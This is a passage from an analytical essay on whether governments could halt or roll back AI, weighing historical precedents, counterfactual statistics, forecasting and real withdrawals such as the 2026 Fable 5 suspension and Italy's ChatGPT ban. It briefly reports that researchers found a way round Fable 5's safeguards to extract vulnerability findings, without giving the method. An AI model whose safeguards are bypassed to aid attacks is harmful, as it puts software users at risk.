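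Many abandoned technologies were also not worth their cost. Work on nuclear-powered aircraft ended partly because of the risk and partly because of the expense. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to drivers who thought petrol cars more masculine, though the limited batteries of the time would explain much of it. He also includes a case from AI, in which the American military's research agency ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" in the early 1990s and moved the money to more practical computing. The agency did this because it was disappointed by AI rather than afraid of it, so the case offers little guidance on giving up a technology that already earns billions.

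AI Impacts, a research group, tries to exclude technologies that offered little gain. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* accepts only cases in which somebody could have expected to gain substantially but held back out of concern for harm to others. However, the project leaves out cases in which people went ahead. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* reviews three cases of people holding back: nuclear power, deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines, and geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet). AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth of that. Opposition has stopped most geoengineering experiments.

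The main weakness of this evidence, according to the same review, is that perhaps nobody was much tempted by geoengineering, since its gains would spread across the whole world and no company could charge for them. AI companies, by contrast, can charge for what they make. One participant in an online discussion, *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, made a similar point in comparing AI with nuclear power, arguing that a developer can train and release an AI system within a year and break even a few years later, which makes politicians more reluctant to restrict it.

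Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, gives examples in which the temptation was stronger. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year. After Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than people think, and that it is a mistake to treat an incentive as irresistible merely because it exists. This is a useful corrective, but most of her examples are delays, and few involve things that society already depended on.

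Historians disagree about whether Japan gave up the gun. Portuguese traders brought firearms to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them in great numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin argued that Japan then went back to the sword for more than two centuries, partly because samurai disliked a weapon with which a farmer could kill them. Maas's list includes the case as a 250-year ban, which other historians dispute. David Howell's *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) describes a countryside full of guns, which farmers used against deer and wild boar. The shogun's government controlled firearms, and the long peace after 1615 gave armies little reason to improve them. If Howell is right, Japan's government regulated a weapon that it had little need to use.

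Research on fossil fuels suggests that searching systematically for precedents is better than collecting famous stories. In *Historical precedents and feasibility of rapid coal and gas decline required for the 1.5°C target* (2021), Vadim Vinichenko, Aleh Cherp and Jessica Jewell searched the records of 105 countries from 1960 to 2018 for every episode in which the use of a fossil fuel fell quickly, and compared these episodes with the declines that climate plans require. About half of the plans needed coal use in Asia to decline faster than it had in any comparable case. The fastest historical declines mostly happened when states felt their energy supplies were threatened and replaced oil with coal, gas or nuclear power. Nobody has assembled a similar record for technologies in general, so any comparison with AI is looser.

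### Where AI is like these cases

A national halt on training more capable AI would be well within precedent. As in the biologists' pause, nobody yet depends on the work that would stop, and the training sites are about as easy to find as nuclear reactors. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that preventing innovation is much easier than preventing the spread of something people already know how to make. Herzog and Parson, who studied twelve moratoria, observe that stopping a new activity upsets fewer established interests than stopping an old one. They add that a halt on a new activity may be less stable, because the technology and the objections to it keep changing.

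A government could also start by regulating AI development and halt it later. Barnett notes that slowing or steering AI development requires largely the same monitoring as stopping it. Americans who want strict rules but no ban might therefore end up giving their government most of what a ban would require.

There are also precedents for withdrawing AI from particular uses, even where people rely on it. Germany shut down nuclear reactors that it used every day, and the early years of Prohibition suggest that closing legal suppliers can cut use by more than half. None of these cases is a precedent for a complete rollback. The closest is the phase-out of CFCs, but people kept all the benefits that the chemicals had provided.

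The phase-out of CFCs under the Montreal Protocol also became easier over time, because the substitutes got better and cheaper. The main substitute for AI is people, and they may get worse at the work the longer they leave it to AI, which would make a later phase-out harder.

These precedents are least informative about technologies that give countries power over their rivals. France didn't threaten Germany by keeping its reactors, and no country could use CFCs to overpower its neighbours. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, but many of the countries that gave up their programmes had a powerful ally to protect them, and the strongest states kept their weapons. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of nuclear technology in the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that researchers mostly treat this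 as a warning. One argues that a rival will never regard a proposal as fair if it locks in another country's lead. To halt AI by treaty today, negotiators would have to persuade China to stop while American companies are ahead, or offer it something in exchange.

A halt to AI might also have to be much more complete than the earlier ones. Building half as many nuclear power stations removes about half the danger, but AI Impacts points out that a single AI system may be enough to endanger the whole world. If so, a treaty that worked as well as the restrictions on nuclear power would still fail. This objection matters most to people who fear a catastrophe, and much less to those who mainly want to keep human work and judgement in use.

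## Judging a supposed change far from anything observed

The historical cases are few and differ from AI in important ways. Researchers could instead study how governments respond to opinion about AI itself, by fitting a line to yearly data on support for restrictions and the strictness of the law, but that line would rest on small changes. In June 2026, about a fifth of likely American voters preferred a temporary ban to strict rules. Asking what would happen if 70% wanted training to stop for good is a far counterfactual, meaning a supposed change that lies outside the available record.

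### Two curves through the same years

Suppose that support for a ban has ranged from 18% to 24% over several years, and that researchers score the strictness of AI law from 0 to 100. Two formulas fit the results about equally well, where s is support and y is strictness:

y = s

y = s − 0.01 × (s − 18) × (s − 24)

Between 18% and 24% support, the formulas never differ by more than 0.09 points, which is far less than the error in any poll. At 70% support, the first gives a score of 70 and the second only 46, because the second curve flattens out. If 46 means strict safety standards and 70 means a halt, only the first formula predicts a halt at that level of support. More data from ordinary years would hardly help in choosing between them.

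King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, use the term model dependence for cases where the answer changes when one reasonable statistical model replaces another that fits the data equally well. In their example, American data could show how far a president's approval rating would fall if inflation rose by two percentage points, but not if inflation rose by 200, although the same software will calculate both. The usual margin of error doesn't reveal the problem, because statisticians calculate it assuming their model is right.

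King and Zeng also proved that models have more room to disagree further from the data. Let g₁ and g₂ be the predictions of two models, x the supposed case, and c a point in the middle of the data where the models agree. Each curve has a maximum steepness, L₁ for the first and L₂ for the second. Then

|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ (L₁ + L₂) × |x − c|

Both curves have the same height at c, so the gap between them can't widen faster than the sum of their maximum steepnesses. Suppose two models agree at 21% support, and in each, one point of support changes strictness by at most one point. At 24% support they can differ by at most 6 points. At 70% they can differ by as much as 98 points on a 100-point scale, so their agreement at 21% puts almost no limit on how much they disagree there.

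The proof limits how far the models can disagree, but it doesn't show that they will disagree, since a straight line sometimes stays accurate far beyond the data. The proof also assumes that the curves have no sudden jumps, so the models could disagree even more in a society like the invented one that ignored every change of less than 30 points.

### Familiar values in an unfamiliar combination

A supposed case that lies outside the data is easier to miss with several variables than with one, because each value may be familiar and only the combination new. King and Zeng test for this by checking whether the supposed case is a weighted average of observed cases. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the data. If you plotted two variables on a cork board and put a nail at each observation, the hull would be the area inside a rubber band stretched around the nails.

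Here are six invented countries, with the share of people who support restricting AI and the share of tasks that depend on it. The last two columns show how far each country is from two supposed cases.

| Country | Support for restriction | Dependence on AI | Distance from 30% support, 30% dependence | Distance from 60% support, 50% dependence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 0.375 | 1.000 |
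| 2 | 20% | 50% | 0.375 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 60% | 10% | 0.625 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 30% | 20% | 0.125 | 0.750 |
| 5 | 20% | 20% | 0.250 | 0.875 |
| 6 | 30% | 10% | 0.250 | 0.875 |

A country with 30% support and 30% dependence is inside the hull, because it is a weighted average of countries 1, 2 and 3, with weights of a quarter, a half and a quarter. A country with 60% support and 50% dependence is outside. Each figure appears somewhere in the table, but support and dependence add up to at most 70 in each of the six countries, so they can't add up to more than that in any weighted average. In the supposed case they add up to 110. Unfortunately, this case matters most for a rollback, because it describes a public that relies heavily on AI and mostly wants less of it.

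A case just outside the hull may still be close to plenty of data, so King and Zeng also measure distance, using a method devised by the statistician John Gower. For each variable, they take the difference between two cases and divide it by the range of the data, then average the results. Both variables in the table have a range of 40 points. Country 4 differs from the second supposed case by 30 points on each, so the distance is

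(30/40 + 30/40) / 2 = 0.75

As a rule of thumb, King and Zeng count an observation as near a supposed case if the distance between them is less than roughly the average distance between pairs of observations, which is 0.4 here. Five of the six countries are near the first supposed case, and none is near the second.

Neither test needs any data on outcomes, so researchers could apply both before agreeing on how to measure the success of a halt. But the results depend on which variables they include. Someone who left out dependence on AI would find that 60% support was within the observed range, and might wrongly conclude that country 3 was enough to answer the question.

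### One extra term in a study of peacekeeping

King and Zeng (2007), in *When Can History Be Our Guide?*, applied both tests to a study of 124 civil wars by Michael Doyle and Nicholas Sambanis. In Doyle and Sambanis's model, the most ambitious kind of United Nations operation, which might oversee elections and reform institutions as well as keep the peace, multiplied the odds of success by 23. Only seven of the wars had such an operation.

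Estimating the effect requires supposing, for each war, that the UN had done the opposite of what it did. None of these supposed cases fell inside the hull, and on average only 1.3% of the observed wars were near any given one. King and Zeng then made one change to the model, letting the effect of a UN operation depend on how long the war had lasted. For the wars as they happened, the old and new models gave almost the same predictions in all but six cases. For the supposed cases, the predictions differed so much that when the old model gave a 50% chance of success, the new one could give almost any chance from 0 to 100%.

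King and Zeng argued that the data couldn't show whether the new model was better or whether UN operations work. Past campaigns against technologies would be an even weaker basis for estimating the chance of halting AI, because they are harder to count than civil wars and have even less in common with one another.

King and Zeng examined 5,814 records, each describing one country in one year, and supposed that every democracy had been an autocracy and vice versa. Only 28.4% of the resulting cases were inside the hull. A case can also move away from the data over time. In the early 1990s, other countries' experience could still serve as a guide to what would happen if Haiti, then partly democratic, became a full democracy. By 1996, conditions in Haiti had worsened so much that other countries' experience was no longer a guide. Similarly, if AI takes over more work every year, then the later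 a majority wants a rollback, the further its situation will be from any recorded case.

### Whether the tests are too strict

Sambanis and the economist Alexander Michaelides later criticised the tests in *A Comment on Diagnostic Tools for Counterfactual Inference* (2008). They ran simulations with data they had created themselves, so they knew whether extrapolation posed any risk of bias. The tests often indicated a risk when there was none, and these false alarms became more common as the number of observations fell relative to the number of variables. Sambanis and Michaelides concluded that the tests were too severe for many of the data sets that political scientists use.

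King and Zeng (2009), in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, replied that their critics had assumed things researchers rarely know, such as the population the data came from. They conceded that their tests might be too cautious if those assumptions were correct, but they defended the warnings about sparse data. If a researcher divides each of ten variables into ten bands, there are 10 billion possible combinations, and a thousand observations leave nearly all of them empty. As an example of extrapolating too far, they quoted Mark Twain, who noted that the Mississippi was getting 1.3 miles shorter every year and calculated that it must have stuck out over the Gulf of Mexico a million years earlier.

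A warning shows only that a prediction rests mainly on the choice of model. The critics are right that this isn't evidence of bias, since a prediction far from the data can turn out to be correct. For AI, the choice of model is close to a guess, because nobody knows how public opinion relates to the halting of a technology. The critics' complaint about false alarms also applies to AI. With only a few years of polls and dozens of variables that might matter, the tests would probably give a warning even about a rise in support from 21% to 26%. A warning is therefore no reason to think that a halt is impossible.

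### A large wish may change the rules

The problem King and Zeng describe is that nobody knows the shape of the curve far from the data. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas had already warned that the curve itself may move. He argued that a model could forecast the economy's next few quarters well and still be useless for judging a new policy. The equations in such a model summarise the decisions of households and firms, which depend partly on what they expect to happen. A new policy changes their expectations and therefore their decisions, so the old equations no longer hold.

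One of his examples is inflation. Economic models showed a lasting trade-off between inflation and unemployment, which suggested that permanently higher inflation would keep output permanently higher. Lucas supposed instead that sellers notice the price of their own goods before they know what is happening to prices in general. When all prices rise unexpectedly, each seller partly mistakes this for extra demand for his own goods and produces more. In a simplified form,

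output = normal output + k × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose k is 0.5 and people have long expected inflation of 2%. A year of 6% inflation then raises output by 2%. If the government keeps inflation at 6% for good, people come to expect it and output returns to normal. The relationship in the old data was real, but it would disappear once the government tried to use it to keep output high.

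How governments have responded to opinion about AI also depends on what people expect. While a fifth of voters want a ban, AI companies and investors can reasonably assume there won't be one. If 70% wanted one, companies might spend far more on lobbying or move their training abroad, and investors might pull out early, as Lindblom would predict. But the change could also help the public. Politicians who can safely ignore a fifth of voters would compete for the support of 70%, and some companies might choose to help write the law rather than fight it. So governments' past responses could overstate or understate what a large majority would get.

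The effect of a public wish to halt AI also depends on how long people expect it to last. Lucas points out that when people know an income tax surcharge is temporary, they spend a larger share of their remaining income than usual, so forecasts based on their usual behaviour are wrong from the start. Similarly, AI companies could wait out a scare that they expected to pass within six months, even if the polls looked the same as at the start of a lasting change.

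Lucas's argument doesn't show how much behaviour would change. He thought people's responses might be predictable if the government announced a new rule that everyone discussed and understood, but not if it made a series of decisions with no announced pattern. The response to a halt with a published date and known inspection rules should therefore be easier to predict than the response to a string of emergency orders.

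### Saying how the wish came about

In *Detecting Model Dependence in Statistical Inference*, a reply to critics, King and Zeng list what researchers can do when a question lies too far from their data. They can accept the uncertainty and report it, or collect observations closer to the supposed case. They can look for a theory that favours one model over the others, or for other consequences of their theory that they can check closer to the data. They can also replace the question with a similar one that the data can answer.

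In *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed criteria for reasoning about events that never happened. They wanted the writer to state clearly what changes and what follows from it, and to change as little established history as possible. The links between the change and its result should be consistent with one another and with the change. They should also agree with well-supported theories and statistical findings, and have further consequences that someone can check against real events.

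"If people wanted AI stopped, it would stop" is too vague, but it can easily be made more specific by supposing, for example, that 70% of American voters wanted to end the training of more capable models and kept wanting this for four years. Changing as little history as possible is harder, because the writer has to explain how support rose from 21% to 70%. Supposing that everyone woke up tomorrow wanting no AI is what political scientists call a "miracle" counterfactual. It can help clarify what we mean by power, but it is a poor basis for predicting what would happen next.

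Whether society could halt AI can depend on why people want a halt, even when polls show the same level of support. Suppose 70% come to want one because an AI system has caused a disaster that killed thousands of people. Foreign governments would have seen the disaster too, and Congress might pass a law within weeks, although support could fade just as quickly. Now suppose that support reaches 70% over ten years, as people gradually lose their jobs to AI. It would probably last longer, but by then many more firms would depend on AI, and foreign governments might have no new reason to stop.

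Changing one thing while keeping everything else the same is also often impossible. If seventy per cent of voters wanted a halt for four years, Congress would hardly stay exactly as it is. King and Zeng quote the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow's remark that "surgical" counterfactuals are no more realistic than surgical air strikes. They suggest supposing that things which normally change together, such as democracy and national income, also change together in the imagined case. For AI, this would mean supposing both a rise in support and whatever caused it.

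The most useful criterion may be that a claim must have further consequences that someone can check. Someone who thinks a disaster would unite governments against AI can look at how governments responded to earlier disasters. The Fukushima accident led Germany to close its nuclear reactors but did not lead France to close its own, which is some evidence against the idea.

### Five steps with an 80% chance each

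One can also divide a worldwide halt into steps that are easier to judge. Legislators have to pass a law, officials have to enforce it, companies have to comply, other countries have to agree to do the same, and the arrangement has to last. Suppose experts give each step an 80% chance.

If the steps are independent, the chance that all five succeed is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

If the five steps all depend on one condition, such as whether the president supports the halt, they succeed or fail together and the chance of a halt is 0.8. But the chance could also be zero. If each step fails in 20 of 100 possible futures, and no two steps fail in the same future, then the failures cover all 100 futures and the halt never succeeds. Something like this could happen if success at one step caused failure at another, for example if Congress would only pass a law too weak to satisfy foreign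 governments. The five probabilities alone are therefore consistent with any chance of a halt from 0 to 0.8.

The steps' chances of success can also rise and fall together depending on why people want a halt. Suppose that each step has a 95% chance after a disaster and a 65% chance after gradual job losses, that the steps are otherwise independent, and that the two origins are equally likely. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of a successful halt is 77% after a disaster and only 12% after job losses, for an average of 44%. Experts who considered only the steps, and not why people wanted a halt, would miss this difference.

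It would be better to ask the experts how likely each step is if all the earlier ones have succeeded. Multiplying those answers gives the right overall probability even if the steps depend on one another. But these questions are hard to answer. To judge whether companies would comply, an expert has to imagine a country where Congress has already banned the training of more capable AI and inspectors are already at work. An expert who keeps thinking of today's Congress will probably give too low an answer.

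Adding steps to a list can also make almost anything look unlikely, especially if some of them aren't necessary. A national halt, for example, doesn't need an agreement abroad. Without that step, the chance of success is 0.41 if the remaining four steps are independent, and at least 0.2 if they aren't.

### Models built from what states want

Economists responded to Lucas partly by building structural models, which use what people or states want to predict how they would behave. Behaviour in such a model can change when the rules change, so researchers can apply the model to a treaty nobody has signed. A very small example is the calculation of how often inspectors must catch cheats for a treaty to hold.

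*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a moratorium on superintelligence as a game between two states that each choose to race or pause. Their choices depend on the gap between their capabilities, how large an advantage the winner would gain, how much harm an uncontrolled superintelligence would do, and how uncertain the technology is. The paper argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium.

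A simpler invented example shows how sensitive such a result can be. Suppose a government expects the other state to pause, and values a joint pause at 0, the expected benefits of racing at 50 and a loss of control over AI at −1,000. Racing is then its better choice only if it thinks the chance of losing control is below 5%. Two governments with slightly different estimates, such as 4% and 6%, would therefore make opposite choices.

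*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models how long countries could sustain a pause planned to last 36 months. A country that was behind would need 12 months to catch up with the leader at the start, but less than six after two years in which everyone complied. In the basic model, a review would have to take place by about month 19 for the agreement to still be holding. This deadline hardly changes if a full-speed AI takeoff would last 36 months instead of 18. Adding matched safety research to the model moves the deadline to about month 25 with the shorter takeoff and month 32 with the longer one.

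In this model, safety research matters much more than the speed of takeoff does on its own. But the model also uses fixed values for things like the cost of monitoring and how far the second country lags behind. Changing one value at a time doesn't show what a different kind of model would predict, which is King and Zeng's objection to relying on such checks.

Structural models are more useful for answering claims about what is possible in principle. If someone claims that self-interested states could never keep to a pause, one coherent model in which they do is enough to refute that claim. Whether the United States and China resemble the states in the model is an empirical question.

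A good enough theory can sometimes be trusted far beyond the data. The political scientist James Morrow, responding to King and Zeng, recalled a college friend who used relativity to work out what the world would look like if light travelled at 30 miles an hour. King and Zeng agreed that theory can be a guide. But physicists had tested relativity many times before anyone relied on it for such a strange case, and no theory of how governments respond to public opinion has passed tests of that kind.

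### Forecasts that depend on an unlikely event

Experts could also estimate directly how likely a halt would be if a majority wanted one. Forecasts can be scored by comparing the probability given with what happened. But a forecast of what would happen if 70% of Americans wanted a halt in 2030 can be scored only if 70% do want one then. If the chance of that is 5%, researchers would need about 20 forecasts with similarly unlikely conditions to be able to score one.

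A forecaster's record on ordinary questions would be little help. Suppose two forecasters both think there is a 5% chance that a majority will want a halt within five years, and no chance of a halt otherwise. One thinks such a majority would succeed nine times out of ten and the other thinks one time in ten, so they put the overall chance of a halt at 4.5% and 0.5%. If there is no halt, they score about 0.002 and 0.00003, which are both excellent. If no majority ever formed, nobody has learned which forecaster was right about what it could achieve.

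Even an accurate forecast could be misleading about how much public support matters. A forecaster might put the chance of a halt at 80% if a majority wanted one, because she thinks only a disaster would produce that majority and the same disaster would frighten governments into acting anyway. The public's wish might then make little difference. To isolate its effect, one could ask her to assume the disaster had happened and estimate the chance of a halt with and without majority support.

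*Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?* (Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock, 2021) looks for a better way to do such thought experiments in international politics. One possibility is to let forecasters practise on simulated worlds, which researchers can rerun with one thing changed. This would give forecasters the feedback that real history can't provide, although someone good at predicting a simulation might be no better than anyone else at predicting Congress.

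Forecasts are most useful for events that will soon either happen or not, such as a vote in Congress on a halt by the end of 2027 or an agreement between the United States and China on inspections. They can also show how much informed people disagree. If experts all read the same account of how a majority formed and gave answers from 5% to 90%, the range would be much more informative than the average.

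## What withdrawals, drills and votes can test

Researchers can gather evidence before a majority wants AI stopped. Governments and companies sometimes withdraw an AI system for other reasons, and they could also do so as an experiment. A withdrawal test is any event or exercise in which people stop using an AI system and somebody records the effects. A few have already happened by accident or during a dispute.

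### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, including its own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic turned both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its other models kept running.

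The shutdown took hours. Willison (2026), a programmer, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. He lost access at 9:59 pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived, and got an error message recommending the older Opus 4.8. *The Law of Stop* (2026) cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down, so either the 90 minutes began later in the evening or the company missed the deadline.

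The government needed no new law. It never published the order, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies a 2018 act on export controls as the most likely basis. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence, and the department has regularly used this power over chip sales to China. Legal commentators cited in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) thought this was the first government order to enforce export controls against access to a running AI model. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The company, valued at $965 billion, still obeyed within an evening, which is evidence against the idea that AI companies are already too powerful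 for a state to overrule.

The government acted because researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. If that is right, the withdrawal left the worrying ability available elsewhere. Anthropic also objected that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by the leading developers, which suggests how much a government might do with powers it already has. Such orders would stop releases, but companies could still train models for their own use. A ban lasting years would probably also be challenged in court.

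### What the customers lost

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, compared 297 programmers who used Fable 5 during its three days on sale with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Among the 297, the share of proposed code changes that named Fable 5 as a helper fell from 82.3% to 0.9%, and three quarters then named Opus 4.8.

The programmers' work was much the same with or without Fable 5. When they had it, the share of proposed changes that reached the finished project within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher, with a plausible range from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher. Each programmer proposed an average of 4.8 changes a day before it came out, 5.0 while it was suspended and 5.2 after it returned.

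Hua's measure would miss some kinds of harm. In a sample of 2,019 changes, the programmers themselves had accepted 95% into the project, mostly without anyone else's approval, so acceptance shows that they were satisfied but doesn't show that the code was good. Over 90% of changes were accepted even before Fable 5, so the rate had little room to rise. After the suspension, only 26.9% of the group's changes named Fable 5 again. Perhaps the programmers hadn't missed it, or perhaps they were put off by Anthropic's announcement that subscribers would soon have to pay extra to use it.

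Computer security firms complained much more. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes a letter, sent within two days, in which over a hundred executives said the order had taken the best models away from defenders. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said the order would cut short an early period of experimentation. These firms were losing a head start over attackers. That may be serious, but it differs from losing a service that a hospital or bank already needs to operate.

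On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day with a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models. The Commerce Department reserved the right to bring the controls back, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). In the same weeks, officials also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

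The restoration is equally consistent with a victory for the industry and with the ordinary end of a dispute in which the government got what it asked for.

The case is good evidence that a state can quickly remove a model that runs on a company's own machines. It involved none of the other difficulties of halting AI. The public had not asked for the withdrawal, so nobody learned whether a majority could have brought it about. Customers had used Fable 5 for three days, which is too short a time for a firm to reorganise its staff around a product. Anthropic promised from the start to restore access as soon as possible, so there was no reason to retrain anyone or cancel a contract. Opus 4.8 also remained available throughout.

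An earlier order came closer to testing the withdrawal of a system that people had used for longer. In February, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a quarrel over military contracts, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). Agencies could turn to other AI suppliers, so this too was a change of product. Yet by late June the government was approving Mythos 5 for some federal agencies. It had apparently found a complete ban hard to maintain, or no longer worthwhile, even in its own offices.

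### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, then lifted the ban four weeks later after OpenAI responded to its objections. Programmers in neighbouring countries kept their access, which gave economists a rare chance to measure AI's effect on programmers' work, but the economists' results differed sharply.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) covers more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France. Among those who belonged to a company or other organisation, the chance of publishing a new version of a program fell by about half on the first two working days without ChatGPT, then recovered. Only about 2.4% of them published a new version on a given day, and broader measures of their output showed no clear change. Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this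 study a year later with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers over 36,000 programmers. In the new study, experienced programmers' overall output didn't change systematically, though they did somewhat less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two days, as if ChatGPT had been slowing them down.

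Both versions cover only the first days of the ban. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal over all four weeks of the ban, the eight weeks before it and the four weeks after. They found that output fell by 6.4%, and that novices, who had seemed to gain from the ban in the shorter study, lost the most. Programmers also took up new programming languages 8.4% less. Bonabi and colleagues point out that software projects go through cycles of design, coding and testing, so a study of only a few days can easily miss the effect.

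The longer window seems more believable, but the disagreement between the estimates matters more than any one of them. Competent researchers using activity on the same website found that one ban had halved output, left it unchanged or cut it by a sixteenth, depending on the window, the measure and the comparison group. Even for a ban that really happened, the estimated effect evidently depends on how researchers model it.

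Some Italians tried to get around the ban. On its first working day, Google searches about virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The average rise over the week was 21 points. The number of people using hidden entry points to Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, rose by about 9%. These figures are better evidence of attempts than of success. Bonabi and colleagues checked whether evasion or a switch to other AI tools could explain their results, and concluded that neither made much difference. Many programmers had little need to evade the ban, since GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, stayed legal.

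ChatGPT was four months old when Italy blocked it. The authority also used the ban much as Washington used its order three years later, to make a company change something before its system could return. A withdrawal used for bargaining gives little idea of what happens when a government wants a system gone for good, because the company can easily end the withdrawal by complying.

### Chinese chatbots in examination week

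China's university entrance examination, the gaokao, leads to a small withdrawal across a whole industry. During exam hours from 7 to 10 June 2025, the most popular chatbots, including Alibaba's Qwen, ByteDance's Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi, stopped recognising photographs so that nobody could send them a picture of an exam paper. Mothership's *China shuts down AI tools during national 'gaokao' exams to prevent cheating* (2025) reports that some of the apps still recognised pictures but refused to answer questions about them, and that the restrictions also affected some university students who weren't sitting the gaokao. As with Fable 5, everyone lost the function because the companies couldn't easily separate the users they wanted to exclude from the rest.

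The restriction returned in 2026. For *高考期间禁用AI拍题答疑？*, the reporters 伍 and 霍 (2026) sent Doubao a picture of a practice paper from outside a Shenzhen school on the first morning of the exams. Doubao refused to answer and displayed a message that the function would reopen after each paper. Yuanbao, Qwen and DeepSeek also refused. According to a notice at the same school, an AI system was monitoring the examination rooms for cheating.

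Of the three cases, only this one involved fierce competitors giving up the same thing at the same time. The translation agencies that would all prefer to stop using AI, provided the others stop too, need the same kind of coordination. It is less clear how the companies managed it. Before the 2026 examination, Baidu said it had received no instruction to restrict its services, and a representative of iFlytek said the same but expected all the major models to apply some limit, according to City News Service. Perhaps each company assumed that the government would be angry with any that didn't restrict its services.

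But the companies disabled only one function, for a few hours, on dates that everyone knew. No company could lose many customers in that time. Candidates can't take phones into the examination anyway, so few people had a strong reason to get around the restriction. The case suggests that a determined government can make rivals stop together, but it doesn't show how long they would tolerate stopping if it were expensive.

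### Outages

Accidents are a harsher test of dependence because nobody has time to prepare. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of those in use by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The update didn't involve AI, but many services evidently depended on that small share of computers.

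AI services have outages too, usually for a few hours, and most users can wait. Even a longer outage would be an imperfect test of withdrawal. People in an outage expect the service to return, so they don't hire or retrain anyone, and the losses per day are probably higher than they would be in a withdrawal with two years' notice. But an outage can also understate the losses, because people can postpone work for an afternoon that they couldn't postpone for a year.

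### Planned periods without AI

A hospital or government agency could switch off its AI for a set period and measure what happens to waiting times, mistakes, overtime and spending. Many hospitals already practise working on paper in case their record systems fail. Managers should decide in advance what would count as failure, because otherwise they could describe almost any result as a success with some difficulties. For example, the test might fail if urgent scans waited more than an hour, spending passed a stated limit, or staff secretly kept using AI on their own phones.

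The length of an exercise can change which institution appears to cope better without AI. Suppose two hospitals each receive 1,000 scans a week and read all of them with AI. Without it, hospital A reads 900 a week and never improves. Hospital B reads only 700 in the first week, but its staff relearn the work and read 25 more each week until they can keep up again, overtaking hospital A in week 10.

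| Weeks without AI | Unread scans at hospital A | Unread scans at hospital B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 300 |
| 4 | 400 | 1,050 |
| 13 | 1,300 | 1,950 |
| 26 | 2,600 | 1,950 |
| 52 | 5,200 | 1,950 |

Hospital A seems to have coped far better after a week, but after a year it has more than five weeks' work waiting, while hospital B needs only some temporary help to clear its backlog. Anyone judging by a one-week exercise would have picked the wrong hospital as the one that could do without AI. Longer exercises, or several of different lengths, would show whether the weekly shortfall is shrinking.

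Announcing the dates also changes the result, because managers can bring work forward, cancel holidays and call in a retired radiologist. Surprise dates are therefore better for studying an emergency withdrawal, and announced dates for studying a planned rollback. Hua also notes that people in trials may work differently when they know researchers are watching, and often don't use the tool researchers assign them.

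Withdrawing AI from a single hospital can overstate or understate how much hospitals in general depend on it. If patients leave for a nearby hospital that kept its AI, the manager will conclude that withdrawal is ruinous, even though patients wouldn't leave if every hospital gave up AI. But if the nearby hospital quietly takes the difficult cases, withdrawal will look easier than it would be if every hospital did it. Researchers could address both problems by including every hospital in a region in the exercise.

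Whatever the design, an ethics committee will approve an exercise only if it expects patients to be safe, and will stop it if they aren't. Organisations therefore mostly test the withdrawals they already expect to survive.

These exercises bear mainly on a rollback. Testing a halt calls for different people in the room.

### Exercises with officials and companies

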